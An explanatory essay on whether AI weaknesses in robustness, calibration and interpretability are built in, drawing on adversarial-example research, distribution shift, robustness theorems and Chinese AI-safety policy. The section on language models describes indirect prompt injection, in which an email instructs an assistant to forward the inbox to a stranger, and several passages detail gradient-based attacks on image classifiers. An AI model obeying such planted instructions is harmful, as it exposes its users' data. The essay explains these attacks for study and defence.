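# Are AI's weaknesses built in? Robustness, uncertainty, interpretability and their effects on society

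## What does it mean to say that AI's weaknesses are built in?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do work for which people need intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or diagnosing an illness. Nearly all AI in use today rests on machine learning, in which a computer works out rules from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. The method has been very successful, but many researchers, and officials in some governments, hold that the method itself brings three weaknesses: systems fail when their inputs change, they do not reliably signal when they are likely to be wrong, and people cannot see how they reach their results.

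Whether AI's weaknesses are built in affects what can be done about them. A manufacturer can repair a fault caused by careless work, but a fault that comes with the method stays until someone finds another method. Until then, the hospitals, banks and courts that use such systems have to plan around it. People who say the weaknesses are built in do not all mean the same thing, and to see where they differ, one needs to know roughly how these systems learn.

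### How a neural network learns from examples

The main tool of machine learning is the neural network, a very large mathematical function. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph, and passes them through layers of simple arithmetic to produce other numbers, such as a score for each possible label. The result depends on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, and large networks have billions of them.

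Before training, the network's parameters are random and its outputs are useless. Engineers collect training data, which consists of examples paired with the right answers, and run the examples through the network. A formula called the loss function measures how far each output is from the right answer. An algorithm works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would reduce the error, then adjusts them all slightly in the better direction. After many repetitions, the average error is low. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is first trained the same way, with stretches of text as the examples and the next word as the right answer.

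Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020), in *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence"), put the whole procedure in one line:

`f* = arg min E_D[ l(f_θ(x), y) ]`

Here x is an input, y is its right answer, f_θ is the network with its parameters set to θ, and l is the loss. E_D is the average over the database D, and "arg min" means choosing, from all the functions the network could compute, the one with the smallest average loss. Zhang and colleagues attach three conditions. The choice of loss function and network design must not depend on the data, the number of examples must grow without limit, and the examples must be complete and free of noise. If all three hold, the chosen function converges on the true relation between inputs and answers. The method has also worked well where they hold only roughly. On ImageNet, a standard library of 14 million pictures, machines got as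 many as half the pictures wrong in 2011. By 2015 a Microsoft network had cut the error rate to 3.57 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for people.

Everything in that line is an average over D, so nothing in it constrains what the network does with an input unlike those in D. Similarly, if you draw ten dots on graph paper, a straight line may pass close to all of them, and so may any number of wavy ones. These curves agree at the dots but diverge beyond the last one. Zhang and colleagues describe the same thing in large networks. When the model is big and the data limited, many settings of the parameters do well on the training data but differ widely on new data.

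Engineers guard against this by testing the finished model on examples they held back, called the test set. But the test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so a good score shows only that the model works on similar data. Xu (2026), in *在伦理之前* ("Before ethics"), gives the example of a self-driving car trained only on motorways and then used in a city. Xu, a doctoral student in philosophy at Wuhan University, compares this to the Chinese tale of a man who dropped his sword from a moving boat and cut a notch in the side to mark the place. Many learning algorithms assume that future data will have the same distribution as past data, meaning the same kinds of cases in the same proportions, and no score on past data can confirm that assumption.

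An average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A model that is right 99 times in 100 may make scattered mistakes, or it may fail on every member of a group that makes up one per cent of the data. And an average over pictures that people happened to take doesn't measure how the model performs on pictures designed to cause mistakes.

### The three weaknesses

Robustness is how well a system keeps working when its inputs or surroundings change. Some changes happen by chance, such as distribution shift, where the data a model is used on differs from the data it learned from. The motorway car in the city is an example. Other changes are deliberate, such as adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model get them wrong.

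Writers use the word "uncertainty" for two different weaknesses. Sometimes they mean that a system's outputs vary, or that nobody can predict them. For example, a user who asks a chatbot the same question twice may get two different answers. At other times they mean that the system's confidence in its answers does not match how often they are right. A model is well calibrated when the two do match, so that 80 per cent of the answers it gives at 80 per cent confidence are correct.

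Predictability and calibration are separate properties. A program that calls coin tosses at random, always with 50 per cent confidence, is unpredictable but perfectly calibrated. A program that always gives the same wrong date for a battle, with 99 per cent confidence, is entirely predictable but badly calibrated. Poor calibration probably harms users more than unpredictability does, because they can't use the program's confidence to decide when to check an answer. It also undermines abstention, which means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", when confidence is low. In language models, the best-known symptom of poor calibration is hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact.

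Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. Secrecy is only part of the obstacle, because an engineer who has a copy of a network can look up all of its billions of parameters, but none is labelled as a reason for an output. Xu observes that developers could publish all of their code and design and still be unable to explain a decision intelligibly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to a gap between the numerical features a network operates on and the concepts people reason with. Researchers have built tools that give post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's output produced afterwards by a separate method. Zhang and colleagues concede that whether these explanations fit the network's inner mechanism is still open to discussion.

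### Three versions of the claim

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the case against present methods with a photograph of the Alps. Inception v3, an image-recognition network of the 2010s, labelled it correctly with 94.39 per cent confidence. The researchers then ran a ten-round attack. Each round used the network's error signal to calculate a small change to the picture that would push the answer towards a mistake. The combined changes were too slight for a person to see, but the network now labelled the picture "dog" with 99.99 per cent confidence.

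The example shows the weaknesses occurring together. A change nobody could see made the network misclassify the photograph, its confidence rose as its answer went from right to wrong, and nothing in the output would have warned a user. But the researchers chose this photograph to make a point, so it does not show how often such errors occur. A network can also be well calibrated on ordinary pictures and still go wrong on one that an attacker has prepared.

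Zhang and colleagues argue that the reason such networks are so easy to fool can only lie in the theory of machine learning itself. Their third condition never holds, because real data always have gaps and noise. Much then depends on the network's design. A network that is too simple misses the pattern, while one that is too complex fits the accidents of its training examples, which is called overfitting. Engineers can reduce this risk somewhat, but when the data are poor, the network's ability to handle new cases drops sharply whatever they do.

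They add a second cause, the features that networks learn. In another experiment, the group examined VGG-16, a network of the same period, and found that unit 147 in a late layer responded most strongly to a small patch of a bird's head. The network was relying on that patch to recognise birds. When the researchers fed it adversarial pictures of people, beer bottles and horses that contained similar fragments, the unit responded just as strongly and the network classified them as birds. A person recognises a dog by meaningful parts, such as its legs, head and tail. On this account, training a network only to lower its average error does not push it to use such parts.

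The second cause explains the Alps picture better than the first, because an overfitted network does badly on ordinary new photographs, and the image networks of those years did very well on them. The reasoning from the three conditions also has a gap. When a condition fails, convergence is no longer guaranteed. This means that nothing in training rules these errors out, but it does not prove that they must occur.

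Zhang and colleagues did not think that all AI must have these weaknesses. They divided its history into generations. The first, symbolic AI, used knowledge that people had written down as rules. Its reasoning was easy to follow, but it could handle only orderly problems in which all the information was available, such as the chess that IBM's Deep Blue played when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The second generation relies on data, and they attributed the fragility and opacity to this generation. They called for a third that would combine knowledge and data with algorithms and computing power. One approach would imitate the brain by linking a part that reasons in symbols to a part that perceives. Another would repair deep learning (the use of networks with many layers) from within. They recommended pursuing both but had doubts about each, because people understand little of how the brain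 works and nobody could tell how much deep learning would gain from better algorithms. The English version, *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence* (2023), also called for this third generation.

Chinese officials have since included the idea of inherent weakness in policy. TC260, a committee under the country's internet regulator, drafts many of China's technical standards for AI. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise in its application. The inherent risks include explainability, robustness, adversarial attack and "unreliable output" (hallucination). The framework covers both senses of uncertainty, but separately. It lists unpredictable outputs under explainability, as a result of black-box processing, and gives confident falsehood its own entry. The application risks include fakes that defeat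 identity checks, AI-assisted cyberattacks and careless staff leaking secrets.

"Inherent" here describes where a risk starts and does not mean that the risk is incurable. In the Chinese text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) the word is 内生, "arising from within", which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) translates as "endogenous". The class includes the illegal collection of training data, sloppy labelling by annotators and the interruption of chip supplies by foreign export restrictions, none of which is a property of an algorithm. The framework also pairs inherent risks with technical countermeasures, which would make little sense if its drafters thought nothing could be done. It classifies risks by origin, so hallucination appears twice, once as a fault of models and once as a danger to life when a self-driving car or a diagnostic system acts on it.

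Later versions kept this division and extended it. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes a third class added in 2025. This class, derivative risks, covers the wider effects of mass adoption on jobs, energy use and education. The 2025 text also added a scale of five risk levels. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that the framework is not binding, but that TC260 had a draft system of standards based on the first version ready within four months. Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026 (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026), with the same three classes and a new appendix on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, highlights that the new text still counts export controls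 as an inherent risk.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues reported that AI did only slightly better than random guessing on multiple-choice questions about textbook diagrams. Many of the limits that looked fixed then have since been overcome, mostly through larger and better neural networks. The preface to version 3.0 describes models that plan long tasks, reason through complex problems and have moved from answering questions to carrying out work. Version 3.0 still uses the heading "inherent risks", though a heading in a policy document is weak evidence about the technology.

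Xu applies the argument to moral philosophy, objecting to writers on the ethics of algorithms who start from a harm, such as discrimination, and demand that engineers design away its cause. Xu considers this unfair to the technology because some harms follow from "innate technical defects" that don't result from negligence. These defects come before ethics and are neutral in themselves. Since engineers cannot remove them, Xu concludes that ethics can govern only their consequences, for example by restricting where a system may operate.

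Xu lists three defects, data dependence, bias and the black box, which only partly match the usual three weaknesses. Data dependence covers the quantity, quality and distribution of data, and dependence on distribution is the robustness problem. The black box is the lack of interpretability. Xu's third defect is bias, where the usual list has confidence and calibration. Xu argues that a learning algorithm has to give some features more weight than others, and so must assume something about how the world is ordered to infer anything. This is correct, but it does not show that unfairness is built in, because whether a system treats people unfairly depends on which assumptions it makes. Xu also traces bias to skewed data and to designers' own leanings, and people can change both.

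The black box raises a similar difficulty. Xu attributes it partly to the complexity of the models, which is a technical cause, but also to trade secrecy and the size of engineering teams, which depend on how companies organise themselves. Xu also mentions researchers who have given up explaining opaque models and instead build models that are readable from the start. If they succeed, opacity belongs to one kind of model and not to machine learning as a whole. Xu's use of the word "innate" is also inconsistent. In some passages the defects are inescapable, in others engineers cannot overcome them "at the present stage", and in the conclusion Xu hopes they can one day be avoided altogether. Even when nobody can remove a defect from a given model, people must still choose whether to use that model for a decision about someone's loan or medical treatment, and that choice is ethical from the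 outset.

### Three senses of "built in"

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing three meanings of "built in" or "intrinsic". In the strictest sense, a weakness is built in when a theorem shows that any system meeting stated conditions must have it. Among the arguments above, Xu's remark that inference requires assumptions comes closest to this. Such a limit is permanent, but it applies only to systems that meet those conditions.

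A weakness may instead be a limit of present methods, meaning that it results from how engineers build and train today's models and that other methods might avoid it. Zhang and colleagues make this claim about fragility and opacity. Their call for a third generation of AI would be pointless if they thought no method could avoid these weaknesses. Such a claim would be supported if the weakness persisted as models of the same family grew and improved, and if it were reduced or absent in systems that work differently.

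Finally, some weaknesses are present shortfalls, which have been shrinking as existing methods improve. Misclassifying familiar kinds of pictures turned out to be one. An observer in 2011, when machines misclassified half of the images in ImageNet, might well have called the failure inherent, but four years later it had nearly disappeared without any change of paradigm. The evidence that a weakness is a present shortfall is this downward trend, and the main risk is that researchers measure it on test data that resemble the training data, where progress comes most easily.

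If a weakness is a provable limit, institutions need permanent safeguards. If it is a limit of present methods, that is a reason to fund research into alternatives. If it is a shortfall, it may justify patience or a delay before the system goes into use. Robustness, calibration and interpretability have to be assessed separately, because a finding about one does not carry over to the others. A single weakness can also belong to more than one category. For example, a theorem may set a minimum for a certain kind of error, while today's models are still far above that minimum but improving.

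## Why do small or unfamiliar changes make a model fail?

The altered photograph of the Alps is hard to explain because the change was so slight. Researchers demonstrated such adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013, and early explanations were that deep networks compute very complex functions. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that much simpler models fail in the same way, and attributed the failure to many small changes in the input adding up to a large change in the output.

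### How thousands of tiny changes add up

The simplest classifier is a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds the results to get a score. Suppose a positive score means "dog" and a negative one "not a dog". A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Ordinary image files store these values in steps of 1/255, the smallest change they can record. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative.

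An attacker who knows the weights can raise every value that has a positive weight by one step and lower every value that has a negative weight by one step. Each change raises the score by about 0.00004 on average, and all 150,528 together raise it by about 5.9. In general, the shift is ε × m × n, where ε is the size of each change, m the average size of the weights and n the number of input values. Linear models commonly turn a score into a probability with the logistic function, and a shift of 5.9 is then enough to raise the probability of "dog" from 5 per cent to 95 per cent.

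If each value instead moves one step up or down at random, as with camera noise, the changes nearly cancel. The typical shift is ε × m × √n, or about 0.015, which is nearly 400 times smaller than the shift from the designed change. For a picture with only 100 values, the designed change would have just ten times the effect of the random one. Most people's intuitions come from three dimensions, where this difference hardly exists.

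Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them largely from nearly linear parts because these are easy to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected many small input changes to add up to a large error, as they can in a linear model. Their "fast gradient sign method" calculates whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the network's error, then shifts every value by the same small amount in that direction. They tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using changes that were visible but left the digits easy for people to read. One network misread 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers.

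The linear argument also helps explain why an example built to fool one model often fools others. Models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a change that lines up with one model's weights also lines up with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time.

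For deep networks, though, the account is incomplete, because it assumes that a network behaves linearly near any given picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that the original and altered pictures usually lay in different linear regions of the network's function, and that the function bent more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic still shows how tiny changes can combine into a large one, but something else must determine which directions are dangerous.

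Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that one might conclude that the model families in use were "intrinsically flawed", meaning that present methods are limited. A deep network can in principle represent a function that resists small changes, but ordinary training does not require it to. They also tested an RBF network, which gives confident answers only for inputs close to a pattern it has learned. It misclassified 55.4 per cent of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2 per cent. However, RBF networks handle ordinary variation in inputs poorly.

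### Patterns that predict well and mean nothing to people

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks give weight to faint patterns nobody can see because those patterns are useful. The paper calls any measurable property of a picture a feature, and a feature is useful if it tends to go with the right label. Some useful features, probably including a dog's ears, are robust, meaning they still point to the right label after the worst small change an attacker can make. Others are non-robust, because a small change can make them point to the wrong label. Training that only lowers the average error rewards both kinds equally.

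Researchers tested this idea by relabelling training pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each picture, they picked a new class at random, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat". To a person, the labels looked like mistakes, with no visible connection to the pictures. The researchers then trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

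The new network classified 63.3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. On a selection of ImageNet classes, it got 87.9 per cent right, against 96.6 per cent with normal training. In a harder version, the researchers always replaced each class's label with the same wrong one, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs right. The invisible changes must therefore have carried real information that a network can use to recognise things such as cats and dogs.

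In the reverse experiment, the researchers built a training set that kept, as far as possible, only the features used by a network they had already made robust. Ordinary training on this set produced a much more robust network than it did on the original pictures, so some of the weakness comes from the data.

The experiments do not show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher had constructed examples that exploit no such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of parameters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the word "features". It argues that if the patterns were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations of pictures from them alone.

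*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small pieces of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The VGG-16 unit that responded to a patch of a bird's head would fit this description.

### When the surroundings change

Models also fail when nobody is attacking them. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) describes systems that do very well in typical situations but fall off a performance "cliff" when a seemingly incidental detail changes.

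Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, measured a milder drop. They trained a network to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from 9,860 patients and tested it on 5,893 patients from the same institution, in a set that ran almost a year later. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network scored 0.76 on test patients from the first set and 0.67 on the second, so it lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

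A drop like this does not prove that the network learned the wrong thing. Jensen and colleagues point out that a change of surroundings can make a task harder for any system, and the second group of patients may have included more difficult cases. But Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a gap that harder cases would not explain so easily. Their COVID-19 models were accurate on X-rays from sources they had seen in training but performed poorly on X-rays from other sources. The researchers attribute this to the networks' ability to pick up differences between X-ray machines or in how patients were positioned.

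Researchers call this shortcut learning. A shortcut is a pattern that goes with the right answer in the training data for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine and everyone else standing at a fixed one. A network that learns to recognise the machine will do well in training and on the test set, because both sets of patients come from that hospital, but it will fail at a hospital that uses one machine for everybody. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists similar cases. Image classifiers relied on photographers' tags, and a model meant to judge sheet metal from sensor readings relied on production speed instead of the forces applied.

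Models learn both shortcuts and non-robust features because training rewards any pattern that predicts the label. A non-robust feature keeps working on ordinary new photographs until somebody deliberately alters it, whereas a shortcut stops working when the circumstance that tied it to the answer disappears.

If every sick patient in the data were scanned on one machine and every healthy patient on another, a model could fit the data equally well by looking at the lungs or at the machine. Neither a learning algorithm nor a person who knew nothing about medicine could tell from those data alone which to use. This limit is strict, but only for a learner with no other information. Engineers can add scans from other hospitals or build in medical knowledge. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) recommends training models to rely on whatever causes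 the outcome, because causes still predict it when conditions change. The paper also notes that methods that discourage shortcuts often lower accuracy on familiar data, where the shortcuts did help.

### Why language models have a further weak point

Conventional software keeps instructions and data apart. A well-built payroll program treats an employee's name as something to print and never runs it as a command. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the documents it is working on as a single sequence of words, with no barrier between instructions and data, and produces its answer from the whole sequence.

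Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The assistant may do it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants the instruction in something the model will read instead of addressing the model directly. The instruction can be ordinary, visible text. The model processes its meaning correctly but treats it as an order, when it is only part of the material to summarise.

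Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, developed a formal measure of how well a model separates instructions from data, and a dataset for estimating it. None of the models they tested separated the two well. Careful prompt wording and further training either barely helped or made the models less useful. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still describes the boundary as unreliable. Developers mark off untrusted text with special symbols and labels, but the survey notes that these markings create no hard barrier. The model receives them as part of its input and has to learn to act on them.

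The evidence points to a limit of present methods. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes a change to the architecture. Language models convert each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it, and ASIDE does this differently for instructions and for data, so the distinction does not depend on labels in the text. The altered models resisted prompt injection better and remained as useful. Complete separation may be harder to achieve, because users sometimes want a model to follow instructions in a document, such as a to-do list. The system must then determine whose instructions to follow, as well as which words are instructions.

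### Does geometry make errors inevitable?

Some researchers have argued that adversarial examples follow from the geometry of spaces with many dimensions, in which case better training could not remove them. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested a task simple enough that they knew the right answer for every point. The model must classify each point in a 500-dimensional space as lying on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million more. Yet when they moved points along the surface of the inner sphere to search for errors, they found them at an average distance of only 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

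They then proved a theorem that holds for any model, whatever its design. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

`Φ⁻¹(p) / √n`

Here n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1 per cent, the distance is about 0.10. The distance is this small because nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. Errors are farthest from other points when they form a cap around a pole, but a cap covering only 1 per cent of the surface reaches almost to the equator, and so comes close to nearly every point.

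The theorem assumes that the data spread evenly over a sphere and that the model makes some errors. It does not apply to a network with quadratic units that Gilmer and colleagues trained on unlimited fresh data, because that network learned a perfect boundary. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that another method yields a nearly perfect classifier for the same spheres, even under attack, from a modest amount of data. The theorem also fits real pictures badly. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contained 1 per cent of the digits and lay 6.59 away from them on average. An ordinary network with a 0.7 per cent error rate had errors only 1.3 away, so the geometry of the digits allowed about five times the robustness that the network achieved.

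Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that does not depend on how often the classifier errs. They treated a picture as a point in a cube, with one dimension for each brightness value, and considered any class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. For a random picture from that class, the chance that the classifier gets it wrong, or that a change of length ε can push it into another class, is at least

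`1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)`

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. U measures how concentrated the class is and equals 1 when its pictures are spread evenly through the cube. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the chance is 99.97 per cent. In a picture of 150,528 values, a change of length 1 can be as little as 0.0026 per value, less than one brightness step. No classifier could be safe for classes spread this evenly.

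But photographs are not spread evenly through the cube. Most points in it look like television static, while neighbouring pixels in a real picture tend to have similar colours. If the densest part of a class is more than about 3,400 times as dense as an even spread, the formula at ε = 1 falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues accept that highly concentrated classes can be relatively safe. They also found that the number of dimensions matters less than people think. Enlarging each MNIST digit by repeating its pixels adds dimensions without making the task fundamentally easier to attack. CIFAR-10 photographs have about as many values as digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels but are far more vulnerable, which they attribute to the photographs' greater variety.

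They concluded that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change. For example, the guarantee that adversarial examples exist is weak if the attacker can change each pixel value only by a capped amount. The guarantee also assumes that the classifier must label every point. A classifier that can abstain may escape the limit, although an attacker could then force it to abstain on pictures it would otherwise get right. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small part of the space. These theorems prove a limit for spread-out data, but nobody knows the exact distribution of real photographs, so nobody can calculate how much of that limit applies to them.

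### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Even if robust classifiers exist, they may have to be less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which this must happen. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. Its first feature equals the class 95 per cent of the time and the opposite value otherwise. Each of the remaining features, say 10,000 of them, is almost pure noise, but its average is 0.03 for class +1 and −0.03 for class −1.

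A classifier that ignores the first feature and averages the 10,000 weak ones is right more than 99 per cent of the time, because the noise cancels and the features' slight correlations with the correct label add up. An attacker who may move every feature by 0.06 can reverse all these correlations, and the classifier then fails almost always. So small a change barely affects the first feature, and a classifier that relies on it alone is right 95 per cent of the time with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with at least 99 per cent accuracy on this task gets at most 19 per cent right under attack, however much data it is trained on.

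In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) asked whether real pictures resemble this constructed task, in which the classes overlap because noise can move an example of one class into the range of the other. They measured how far apart the classes are in four standard image datasets, defining the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any single pixel value.

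| Collection | Usual size of attack | Smallest distance between training pictures of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

In every collection, the attack can move a picture less than halfway to the nearest picture of another class. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, this holds after the researchers set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy pictures.

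They then proved that if the classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and also robust to every change of size up to r. One such classifier assigns each picture to the class with the nearest member. An unaltered picture is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. A change of size up to r can increase the first distance to at most r and reduce the second to no less than r, so the picture's own class is still at least as close as any other.

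Yang and colleagues based their result on finite collections of pictures, and a larger sample might contain dogs that look more like cats. Their theorem proves that a robust classifier exists but doesn't provide a way to build it, because the classifier has to know every possible member of each class. Existing training methods produced classifiers that fell well short of this one, and the researchers blamed the methods. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise describes the difficulty as learning robust classifiers that carry over to new pictures, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

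The two theorems are compatible because they concern different data. Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for tasks where the only robust evidence is imperfect. Such tasks surely exist, and a doctor reading a blurred scan may face one. For clean photographs of distinct objects and attacks of the usual size, the measurements by Yang and colleagues make a strict trade-off unlikely, so the limit there probably comes from present methods.

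### Why ordinary training misses the robust solution

Even if robust classifiers exist, training may not find them because it minimizes average loss, which can fall while performance on rare points gets worse. Gilmer and colleagues started a quadratic network at a perfect solution to their spheres task, with no errors anywhere, and continued training it in the usual way. Its average loss kept falling as it became more confident on typical points, but its worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors.

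Theorists have proved something similar for small networks. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) shows that in two-layer networks, the standard training method, which adjusts parameters step by step, leads to fragile solutions even when robust ones exist. The proof assumes that the training examples are few relative to the number of input values and to how much they resemble one another. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) reaches the same result for data that form widely separated clusters, where robustness should be easy to achieve. Both papers prove a limit of present training methods, and only for networks far simpler than those in use.

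A model can also be fragile because it has too few parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) measured fragility by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, they showed that if a model with p parameters closely fits n training examples, each with d input values, this constant must be at least of the order of √(nd/p). A model with as many parameters as examples can fit the data, but its constant is then at least around √d, or 28 for MNIST's 784 values. To bring the constant down to about 1, the model needs roughly n × d parameters.

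The theorem requires three things:

- The model's output must vary smoothly with its parameters, which must not be enormous.
- The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, a condition related to the geometry of the spheres, under which any smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost every point.
- The labels must contain some noise, and the model must fit the training data more closely than the noise justifies.

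Bubeck and Sellke applied the rule to ImageNet, in a calculation they called "highly speculative". Each picture has about 200,000 values, but they guessed that photographs vary in only about a hundredth as many independent ways. A robust model would then need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas the networks researchers were training for robustness at the time had 100 million to 1 billion.

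This is a provable limit on small models that larger ones can escape, though a model with enough parameters may still be fragile. The number of parameters required also grows with the number of training examples, n. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about the inputs and obtains a weaker bound, √(n/p), where p is the number of parameters. Under this bound, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later work that extends the law to the loss functions commonly used for classification.

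### People as a partial counterexample

People recognise dogs and digits very well, and changes of 1/255 per pixel value do not disturb them. Human vision therefore counts against any claim that all learners must have this fragility.

People are an imperfect counterexample, however. Researchers keep attacks small enough that people will not notice them, which is partly why people pass the test. Attacks designed for human vision would look different, and optical illusions suggest that some would succeed. Tsipras and colleagues add that people score lower than machines on certain benchmarks, as they did on ImageNet by 2015, and suggest that machines may owe part of that lead to brittle patterns that people do not use. If so, a network restricted to what people can see might become as robust as a person but lose some of its lead.

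## How far can training and testing make models robust?

Engineers cannot give a network a list of the patterns that people see, but they can discourage it from relying on fragile ones. In adversarial training, they slightly alter each training picture so that the network tends to misclassify it, then train the network on the altered picture with the original label. A faint pattern that a tiny change can reverse then no longer predicts the label, so the network has to learn sturdier patterns. This is the main defence for image classifiers, and developers of language models use a version of it too.

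### Training on the worst allowed change

Ordinary training minimises an average loss. Adversarial training puts a search for the worst case inside the average, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write in this form:

`min over θ of E_D[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]`

This formula extends the one for ordinary training with δ, a change to the picture, and S, the set of changes an attacker may make. For CIFAR-10, researchers usually let S contain every change that alters each pixel value by at most 8/255. The inner maximum is the loss after the most damaging of these changes, and training adjusts θ to make that loss as small as possible on average.

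Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so engineers search for a change that comes close. They start from a small random change, then repeatedly apply the fast gradient sign method with a step of 2/255. After each step, they bring any value more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit. Ten rounds are common, and they make a training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

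Robust training also needs far more data than ordinary training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, but Bartoldson and colleagues also trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images. The run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though the images are only 32 by 32 pixels.

Using one round instead of ten saves most of the extra computation, but it can cause a failure called catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the one-round attack it trains on but loses its resistance to stronger ones. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), researchers report that the strongest one-round recipe they knew of failed about half the time. They added a guard that monitors a warning statistic, and none of their next four runs failed. A small network trained this way classified 50.45 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs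 correctly. In their comparison, only a method with several rounds scored higher, and it took several times as much computation.

The loss of accuracy is harder to see, because papers on robust models seldom report what the same network scores after ordinary training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) made that comparison for 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. Where Bunzel could find an ordinary score for exactly the same architecture, robust models were less accurate on unaltered pictures by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, a collection similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. A company that switched to a typical robust ImageNet model would therefore get about one more unaltered picture wrong in every 12.

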